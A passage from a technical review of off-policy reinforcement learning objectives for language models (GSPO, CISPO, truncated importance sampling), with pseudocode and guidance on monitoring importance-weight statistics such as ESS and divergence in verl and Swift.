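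Later experiments do not support the stronger claim that GSPO resolves the instability. Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on mathematics and varied the number of optimiser steps per batch. The table shows average accuracy on four benchmarks at each run's best checkpoint:

| Optimiser steps per batch | GRPO | GSPO |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54.0% | 59.9% |
| 8 | 57.0% | 59.1% |
| 16 | 51.1% | 58.3% |
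| 32 | 52.4% | 50.0% |
| 64 | 48.6% | 47.6% |

GSPO's advantage disappears at 32 steps per batch. The GSPO run with the highest score, at four steps per batch, collapsed around step 1,200, shortly after its responses had grown to more than 3,000 tokens. The score doesn't reflect this collapse because it comes from the run's best checkpoint.

In *Stale but Stable*, GSPO scored 1.0 points higher than GRPO at a lag of one step and 1.3 higher at a lag of eight. But without additional stabilising methods, both collapsed in high-lag training, GRPO at step 429 and GSPO at step 424. Khatri and colleagues also saw several GSPO runs diverge. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint rescued the 8-billion-parameter model but not a larger mixture-of-experts model.

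Shen and colleagues argue that GSPO's length normalisation makes training unstable by letting long responses dominate the update. Their method, VESPO, multiplies each response's gradient by $W^{a}e^{b(1-W)}$, where $W$ is the full response weight. This multiplier is one at $W = 1$ and falls smoothly towards zero for extreme weights. Training was stable with $W$ but collapsed around step 350 when they replaced it with the length-normalised $W^{1/T}$. A simpler explanation for the collapse is that normalisation brings extreme weights so close to one that the multiplier barely reduces their gradients. With their settings for positive advantages ($a = 2$, $b = 3$), a weight of 148 gives a multiplier near zero, but its normalised value of 1.005 gives 0.995. GSPO avoids this problem by using a very narrow clipping range.

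### GSPO without its weights

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, tested whether GSPO needs its ratio as a weight. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics problems and updated the sampler after every eight optimiser steps. One version was GSPO without dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation. The other kept the same clip but set the multiplying ratio to one. The two learning curves mostly overlapped. The paper calls the result preliminary and suggests that GSPO works because its clip limits updates, not because its weights correct for differences between the sampler and the model being trained.

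This result was almost inevitable because the clipping limits were only 0.0006 below one and 0.0008 above, so removing the ratio changed the gradient of any response inside the range by less than 0.1%. Responses whose probability has moved against their advantage can lie outside the range and keep their gradient, but even a ratio of 1.01 changes the gradient by only 1%. The experiment shows that GSPO can train without a working importance correction, but it does not test whether a correction based on the full response weight would have helped.

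The same authors found that GRPO also performed almost identically with and without its token ratios on grade-school mathematics, which agrees with the experiments in the previous section. The result does not extend to engine mismatch. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* trained a 30-billion-parameter model with an 8-bit sampler and one optimiser step per batch, so the token ratio corrected only for mismatch, and removing it caused training to collapse rapidly.

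### How CISPO keeps every token

MiniMax (2025) developed CISPO for M1, a 456-billion-parameter reasoning model. In early experiments, GRPO's clip removed words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck" from updates. These words often mark a change of direction in the model's reasoning. The base model gave them low probabilities, so a small increase could produce a large ratio. For example, a rise from 0.010 to 0.013 gives a ratio of 1.3, which exceeds an upper limit of 1.2. A token that starts above 0.84 cannot reach that limit, because its probability cannot exceed 1. MiniMax took 16 optimiser steps per batch, and clipped tokens contributed nothing to the later ones.

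CISPO maximises

$$L = \frac{1}{\sum_i T_i}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \text{sg}\big[\min(r_{i,t},\,c)\big]\,A_i \log \pi(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

where $c$ is the cap and sg (stop-gradient) tells the software to treat the value in brackets as a constant. The general formula also has a lower limit on the ratio, but MiniMax set it so that it had no effect.

Under this objective, each token's gradient is $\min(r,c)\,A\,\nabla \log \pi$, divided by the total number of tokens. The weight $\min(r,c)$ is always positive, so every token with a nonzero advantage keeps its gradient. In PPO, the gradient passes through the ratio, so a token whose ratio is clipped to a constant has zero gradient. With a cap of 5, a token that has become 100 times as likely has a weight of 5 in CISPO whatever the sign of its advantage, while in PPO its weight is 0 if the advantage is positive and 100 if it is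 negative.

### The biases that remain in CISPO

CISPO is token-level truncated importance sampling with a fixed cap. Khatri and colleagues describe it this way and cite Ionides, whose cap rises with the sample size. Because CISPO's cap stays fixed, tokens whose weights exceed it remain underweighted however large the batch is. MiniMax calls the gradient "slightly biased" for this reason.

The cap is probably not the main source of bias when drift is small. If the log ratio has a standard deviation of 0.045, as in the earlier two-token example, a ratio of 5 is about 36 standard deviations from the centre, so only rare tokens that change sharply would reach it. Khatri and colleagues found no significant difference between caps of 4, 5 and 8. CISPO also has the bias of token ratios, which do not correct for the text before and after each token. If the training software recomputes the denominator,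 the ratio also leaves out engine mismatch.

Unlike PPO, CISPO does not stop raising a token's probability after a large increase. It also lacks PPO's tendency to bring ratios back towards one when advantages are noisy, because its weights do not depend on the sign of the advantage. CISPO's update therefore estimates the policy gradient better than PPO's clipped update, but restrains the learner less.

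*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* criticises CISPO on these grounds and also tests a similar method. The paper's basic method caps token ratios at 5, stops their gradients, and adds a PPO-style switch. Without the switch, it is nearly the same as CISPO, except that it does not divide by length and its ratio includes engine mismatch. On the 30-billion-parameter model with an 8-bit sampler, training without the switch collapsed early at two and four optimiser steps per batch, despite the cap and Routing Replay.

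### Comparisons of CISPO with other objectives

MiniMax trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same mathematics problems using CISPO, GRPO and DAPO, a variant of GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit and several other changes. CISPO scored highest on the AIME 2024 exam after the same number of steps, and it matched DAPO's performance in half the steps. CISPO used DAPO's methods for selecting prompts and penalising long answers, so the comparison with DAPO isolates the effect of the objective better than the comparison with GRPO.

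CISPO had a smaller advantage in the largest independent comparison. Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a lag of up to eight steps, and fitted a curve to each run to estimate the pass rate it would eventually reach. The estimates for CISPO and GSPO were both much higher than for DAPO, and CISPO was slightly ahead of GSPO late in training.

When Khatri and colleagues replaced CISPO with DAPO's objective in their final training recipe, in runs of 16,000 GPU hours, the estimated ceilings no longer differed by more than the error margin of 0.02. CISPO did approach its ceiling faster, with a fitted efficiency exponent of 2.01, compared with 1.77 for DAPO. The final recipe also calculated the model's last layer at higher precision, which reduces engine mismatch. That change alone had raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in the earlier recipe,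 so part of CISPO's initial advantage may have come from tolerating mismatch better. Khatri and colleagues still prefer CISPO because DAPO's ceiling depended heavily on its clipping limit and GSPO sometimes diverged.

Shen and colleagues found the opposite ranking on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base with eight optimiser steps per batch. CISPO collapsed around step 280 and scored 48.7% at its best checkpoint, below GRPO at 57.0% and GSPO at 59.1%. They attribute the collapse to CISPO not sufficiently controlling variance over whole responses. The mixture-of-experts architecture alone does not explain the difference, because Khatri and colleagues trained a larger mixture-of-experts model stably with CISPO. Khatri and colleagues used higher precision in the last layer and sent new weights to the sampler during generation, while Shen and colleagues split a large batch from one sampler into eight parts. No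 experiment has changed these factors one at a time.

Truncation also seems to help without a change of objective. In *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, adding truncated importance sampling to GRPO raised accuracy on all five benchmarks for a 1.7-billion-parameter model at a staleness setting of 128.

All these comparisons use tasks whose answers can be checked automatically. MiniMax also trained M1 with CISPO on open-ended tasks such as creative writing, using generative reward models for feedback, but it compared CISPO with GRPO and DAPO only on mathematics. It is therefore unknown which objective is most stable with learned preference rewards.

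The table compares the four methods, using "ratio" for whatever quantity each one limits:

| Method | Unit | What it limits | What happens beyond the limit | Main bias | What the logged ratio shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Token | Changes in the direction the advantage favours | The token loses its gradient | No correction for the surrounding text; clipping depends on the sign of the advantage | Drift from the anchor policy on sampled tokens |
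| GSPO | Response | The average log ratio, in the direction the advantage favours | The whole response loses its gradient | Almost no correction for the sampler; strictness depends on length | Change in perplexity; its ESS is always near the maximum |
| CISPO | Token | The size of the weight | The token keeps its gradient, with the cap as its weight | No correction for the surrounding text; the fixed cap underweights some tokens | Token drift and token ESS, if logged before capping |
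| Truncated importance sampling | Token or response | The size of the weight | The sample keeps its gradient, with the cap as its weight | Too little weight on what the sampler rarely writes; token versions also ignore the surrounding text | Concentrated or missing weight, if logged before capping and against the sampler's own probabilities |

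## Monitoring a training run

Many of the failures described so far leave some trace in the raw weights, but training logs often contain weights that the software has already capped, or ratios computed against the wrong policy. Monitoring therefore depends on storing the right probabilities and computing each statistic before the software caps, clips or normalises the weights.

### What to store

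For every token, the system needs to store the sampler's log probability after any temperature scaling or top-p truncation. It also needs the log probability that the training software computes for the same token with the sampler's model weights, to distinguish policy lag from engine mismatch. The system doesn't need to store the learner's current log probability because the training step computes it anyway.

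In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, rounding can change a log probability near −5 by up to 0.016. This is close to the mismatch of 0.02 per token that Li and colleagues measured with an 8-bit sampler, so storing log probabilities in 32 bits is safer.

Two other mistakes on Li and colleagues' list corrupt the inputs to the weight calculation. If the system passes text instead of token identifiers to the training software, the software may split the text into different tokens than the sampler generated. If the system drops responses because of their reward, or postpones long ones, the batch is no longer a random sample of what the sampler generates. The average weight may then differ from one even if the probabilities are exact, so the statistics should cover every generated response, including those that a filter later removes.

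The run should also stop or trigger a warning if the sampler's recorded probabilities are missing. In Swift, the optional mask for poorly scored responses uses these probabilities if they exist. Otherwise, it uses the older policy's probabilities from the training software, which hides any mismatch between the sampler and that software.

### The computation

The pseudocode below works with log weights throughout.

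```
# For each token t of response i:
#   log_mu    sampler's recorded log probability
#   log_old   training software, sampler's model weights
#   log_pi    training software, learner's current weights

lag[i,t]      = log_pi[i,t]  - log_old[i,t]
mismatch[i,t] = log_old[i,t] - log_mu[i,t]
token[i,t]    = lag[i,t] + mismatch[i,t]     # log token ratio
response[i]   = sum over t of token[i,t]     # log response weight

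logsumexp(x)  = max(x) + log(sum(exp(x - max(x))))

summary(x):                                  # x holds n log weights
    a = logsumexp(x)                         # log of the sum
    b = logsumexp(2 * x)                     # log of the sum of squares
    log_mean      = a - log(n)
    ess_fraction  = exp(2*a - b) / n
    largest_share = exp(max(x) - a)
    above_cap     = share of x above log(cap)

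summary(token);  summary(response);  summary(mismatch)
divergence = -mean(response)                 # nats per response
clipped    = share of tokens or responses with gradient set to zero
k_hat      = pareto_fit(exp(pool - max(pool)))
             # pool: log response weights from several batches
```

In 32-bit arithmetic, a weight overflows once its logarithm exceeds about 88, and its square overflows at about 44. Subtracting the largest log weight from all the log weights before exponentiating prevents both overflows. For log weights of 100, 99 and 98, the function exponentiates 0, −1 and −2, and gives an ESS of about 2.0 and a largest share of 67%. The subtraction cancels out of both figures and does not affect k-hat.

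The system should run this check before each optimiser step. k-hat needs a pool of about 2,000 responses to be reasonably precise, so it is better suited to occasional checks than to an alarm at every step. The version of ESS that accounts for advantages adds the logarithm of each advantage's absolute value to the log response weight and leaves out responses with zero advantage.

### What verl and Swift log

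verl's *Rollout Correction Helper Module* (2025), the code behind that library's importance weights, calculates some statistics from raw weights and others from capped ones. The table compares it with Swift's documentation, which does not specify whether its average weight and ESS come before or after the cap.

| Statistic | verl | Swift |
|---|---|---|
| Average weight | After the cap | Not specified |
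| ESS | After the cap; long responses count more | Not specified |
| Largest weight | After the cap for token ratios, raw for response weights | Not listed |
| Share beyond the limit | Raw | Share that the system capped or masked |
| KL divergence | Raw, per token | Raw, per token |
| Chi-squared divergence, tokens | Raw | Raw |
| Chi-squared divergence, responses | Raw, from the product of token ratios | From the geometric mean of token ratios |
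| k-hat and largest share | Not logged | Not listed |

Both use a default cap of 2. In most cases, verl limits log weights to between −20 and 20 before exponentiating them, which affects only extreme values. When each response has a single weight, verl copies it to all the response's tokens and computes ESS over tokens, so a 5,000-token response counts 50 times as much as a 100-token one.

The cap makes the logged ESS hard to interpret. The ESS fraction of capped weights cannot fall below their average divided by the cap. With a cap of 2 and an average near 1, the ESS fraction that verl logs therefore stays above about 50%, however unequal the raw weights are.

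Measuring the weights after they are capped at 2 can also keep suggested warnings from triggering. *Rollout Correction* (Li, 2025), the guide to this part of the library, includes example code that warns when the average weight is outside 0.5 to 2.0, the ESS is below 30%, or the standard deviation is above 1. When every weight lies between 0 and 2, the average cannot exceed 2, the standard deviation cannot exceed 1, and the ESS can fall below 30% only if the average is below 0.6. In the log-normal model at 1 nat of divergence, the raw response ESS is 13.5%, but the capped ESS is 49% and the capped average is 0.65, so none of the three warnings would trigger.

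The chi-squared figures are more useful because they come from raw ratios. Li's example code warns when the token-level value exceeds 1, which means the average squared ratio exceeds 2. This is the same condition as the 50% token ESS rule in the Countdown study, except that verl's ratio can include engine mismatch as well as lag.

Li describes the token-level figure as always non-negative, which is true of the exact divergence but not of an estimate from a batch. If every weight in the batch is 1/2, the average squared weight is 1/4 and the logged value is 1/4 − 1 = −0.75. A clearly negative value always means that the raw average weight is below one, so it is a warning sign of missing weight.

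The ratio's numerator depends on the mode. In Li's "decoupled" mode, it is the training software's probability before it starts on the batch, so the statistics omit drift during the batch's own optimiser steps. In a synchronous loop, they therefore reflect only engine mismatch. In "bypass" mode, the numerator is the learner's current probability. With importance weights switched off, the library can still log KL and chi-squared divergence, but it does not log the average weight or ESS.

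Swift has a separate switch for logging without correction, and correction is off by default. Its response-level figures can fail to show a collapse because they use the geometric mean, as GSPO does. For 1,000-token responses at 1 nat of divergence, the log-normal model gives a chi-squared value of about 6.4 with the exact response weights and −0.002 with the geometric mean. For 5,000-token responses at 5 nats, the exact weights give about 22,000 and the geometric mean still gives −0.002.

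### Low ESS with an average weight near one

The following interpretations come mostly from the definitions of the statistics. Experiments support two of the remedies, refreshing the sampler and shrinking the step when ESS falls, but no study has tested the whole scheme.

An average near one suggests that the batch contains the responses that should have large weights, but too few of them for a stable estimate. The average may still depend on chance: in the earlier batch of eight, it is exactly one, but one response accounts for half of it. Another batch from the same two policies might have no such response, and its average would be near 0.5.

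Splitting the largest log importance weights into lag and mismatch shows which remedy fits. If lag dominates, copying the learner's parameters to the sampler removes it, and a smaller step limits the damage from the current batch. If mismatch dominates, copying the parameters won't help much, because the two pieces of software will still compute different probabilities from the same parameters.

When a single token accounts for nearly all of a response's log weight, and that token's contribution comes entirely from mismatch, the problem looks like a numerical fault. It is reasonable to discard the response while someone finds the cause. Discarding responses whose weights are large because of lag is harder to justify.

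### High ESS with an average well below one

Here the weights are nearly equal because the batch lacks the large ones. The logged figures are enough for a rough significance test. If $f$ is the ESS fraction and $n$ the number of responses, the standard error of the average weight $\bar w$ is about

$$\bar w\,\sqrt{\frac{1/f - 1}{n}}$$

With 512 responses, an ESS of 95% and an average weight of 0.6, the standard error of the average is 0.006. Ordinary noise among the observed weights cannot explain the average's 0.4 shortfall from its expected value of one. The test must use the average rather than the median, which is often below one in a healthy run.

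The average of the mismatch ratios helps locate the cause. It should also be one, and updates to the learner after generation don't affect it. If it stays below one as batches accumulate, the generation software is probably discarding unlikely tokens. Turning off this truncation, or restricting the learner to the tokens the sampler kept, fixes the problem. If the mismatch ratios average one and only the response weights average below one, the learner has probably moved towards text that the sampler rarely generates, and the sampler needs new model weights.

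Reducing the step size is a poor remedy for this pattern. The update has little noise, but it averages over the wrong set of responses, and smaller steps in the same direction don't correct that.

### Healthy token statistics with collapsed response statistics

Long responses produce this pattern even with modest drift, as in the earlier example where every token ratio is 1.045 or 0.955. Whether it matters depends on the loss. It is a problem for a method that multiplies gradients by response weights, which then needs a more recent sampler, a shorter lag or a different weight.

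For a method that uses token ratios, the response statistics measure how far the surrounding text has drifted, which the loss does not correct. They do not establish that this drift is harmful. For example, the Countdown runs with an 8-bit sampler were stable despite the drift. The summed log ratio of a long response stayed constant in those runs, but its magnitude grew by about 0.7 nats per step with a stale sampler. A constant sum therefore suggests that the software is causing the mismatch, while a sum that grows in magnitude suggests lag.

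It also helps to check how many tokens account for the lag. Li and colleagues studied runs with a stale sampler and score centering, a correction that subtracts the sampler's average gradient at each position. They found that 1% of tokens accounted for 78% of the total lag at step 5 but only 11% at step 40. When a few tokens account for most of the lag, discarding the affected responses may be enough. Once the drift has spread across the text, discarding every affected response would remove most of the batch, so refreshing the sampler is better.

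### A rising clipped fraction with stable ESS

Many tokens can cross a clipping limit without any of them having an extreme ratio. Suppose a third of the tokens have a ratio of 1.15 and the rest 0.925. The average ratio is 1, token ESS is 98.9%, and PPO's usual range of 0.8 to 1.2 clips nothing. After another optimiser step the ratios are 1.25 and 0.875. Token ESS is still 97%, but PPO now clips a third of the tokens with positive advantages.

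In this case the weights are fine, but the learner is moving too far on a single batch. A lower learning rate or fewer optimiser steps per batch addresses this. If the clip compares the learner with its own state before the batch, refreshing the sampler more often doesn't help, because the ratios already restart at one with every batch.

If the software computes effective sample size (ESS) after capping the weights, the ESS may be stable only because the cap is masking drift. Comparing it with the raw ESS, computed before the cap, shows whether this is the case. GSPO has to be assessed separately because its narrow limits clip a large share of responses in normal operation.

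### Comparing with fresh responses

All these statistics are indirect. A more direct test is to generate fresh responses from the learner, compute an ordinary policy gradient from them, and compare it with the weighted gradient from the old batch.

Li and colleagues ran this test on saved checkpoints. They measured the error as the length of the difference between the corrected gradient and an on-policy gradient. They measured the noise as the length of the difference between two independent on-policy gradients. With score centering and a stale sampler, the error grew in proportion to how far the learner had moved and reached 2.5 times the noise by step 40. With token ratios capped at 2, the error stayed within the noise throughout.

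Passing the test does not guarantee that a run is training well. The model trained with capped ratios still ended with less than half the accuracy of the on-policy model. Errors too small to detect in one update may add up over many, although the accuracy gap could also reflect slower learning.

Noise makes the plain difference between two gradients look larger than the bias. Four independent batches remove this problem. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be weighted gradients from two old batches, $h_1$ and $h_2$ gradients from two fresh ones, and $b$ the bias. Then

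$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g_1 - h_1)\cdot(g_2 - h_2)\big] = \|b\|^2$$

because the noise in the first difference is independent of the noise in the second. A single measurement can be negative, so it takes several to draw a conclusion. A random subset of the gradient's coordinates saves memory.

The fresh responses still come from the generation software, so this comparison mainly tests for policy lag. Testing for engine mismatch requires responses from software that reproduces the training probabilities exactly, such as VeXact.

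A version without gradients takes less compute. The system scores the fresh responses with the sampler's old parameters and computes their log response weights. The average of these log weights estimates $D'$, the divergence that determines how many of the sampler's responses a batch needs. The share of fresh responses with weights above the old batch's maximum estimates how much of the learner's behaviour that batch missed. In the earlier example with 10,000 outcomes, about half the fresh responses would have a weight of 5,000.5, while the largest weight in a typical old batch is 0.5.

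Li and colleagues used 256 fresh responses per run to calculate the share of divergence that comes from tokens the initial model almost never writes. Across checkpoints of the 1.7-billion-parameter model, this share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the loss of accuracy, compared with 0.74 for divergence on the sampler's text. The difference is small, but the collapses described earlier were visible only in the fresh responses.

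### Varying the cap

Another test computes the update from the old batch with several caps on the weights, such as 2, 8 and none, and checks whether the update's direction changes. In the batch of eight, suppose only the response with weight 4.0 is correct and has a reward of 1. The plain weighted average reward is 0.5 without a cap, 0.25 with a cap of 2 and 0.125 with a cap of 1. The estimate depends almost entirely on the cap, so the batch itself provides little evidence. If the correct response had a weight of 0.8 instead, the average would be 0.1 in all three cases.

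This test cannot detect missing responses. When every weight is 1/2, for example, all caps above 1/2 give the same update. The test is therefore most useful alongside the average weight, which falls when responses are missing.

### Costs

Li puts the overhead of verl's correction and logging at 1–3% of computing time and about 1% of model memory. The forward pass with the sampler's weights takes much longer. In the Countdown study, it took 54 seconds, almost half of each DLC step, though a redundant calculation accounted for about 19 of those seconds. That pass also computed probabilities for 128 candidate tokens at every position, whereas monitoring needs only the probability of the token the sampler chose. If running the pass in full at every step takes too long, a system could run it on a sample of responses.

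In the same study, generating 512 fresh responses took about 6.5 seconds, but each had at most 377 tokens. For reasoning models that write tens of thousands of tokens per response, it makes more sense to run the direct tests only at the start of training, after any change to the software, and when another statistic looks wrong.

### Which thresholds have support

nano-verl's *Rollout Importance Sampling* (2025), a guide to an earlier version of verl's correction, has most of the same warning levels as Li's example code. It also lists "ideal" values, such as an ESS above 50% and a standard deviation below 0.5. Li reports tens of thousands of GPU hours of validation for the library's preset configurations, but neither guide gives experiments for the warning levels.

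| Threshold | Origin | Support in language model training |
|---|---|---|
| Token ESS below 50%, or token chi-squared above 1 | Li and colleagues; Li | Three runs of one model on Countdown; no clear benefit in a single larger run |
| Response ESS relative to its value without lag | Huang and colleagues | Used to scale the learning rate in several tasks; no fixed alarm level |
| ESS below 30% | nano-verl; Li | Convention |
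| Average weight outside 0.5 to 2.0 | nano-verl; Li | Convention |
| KL divergence above 0.1 per token | nano-verl; Li | Convention |
| More than 30% of tokens masked | nano-verl | Convention |
| k-hat above 0.63 for 512 responses, or 0.70 for 2,048 | Statistical research | None |
| Largest share above 1% | Proposal by Chatterjee and Diaconis | None |

The right KL threshold depends on the weighting method. For token ratios, a threshold of 0.1 nats per token would have given a slightly early warning on Countdown, where capped ratios began to fail at 0.15. For response weights, the same threshold is far too late, because 0.1 nats per token adds up to 100 nats over a 1,000-token response. In the log-normal model, response ESS at that length falls to 30% at only 0.0006 nats per token.

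A reference value measured on the same system is safer than a threshold borrowed from another. Huang and colleagues take their reference value from the first step of training without lag, or from an average over a few such steps. The experiments behind the first two rows all used automatically checked tasks. A team using a learned preference reward can record the same kind of reference value at the start, then use the comparison with fresh responses to find out how far ESS can fall before the update changes.
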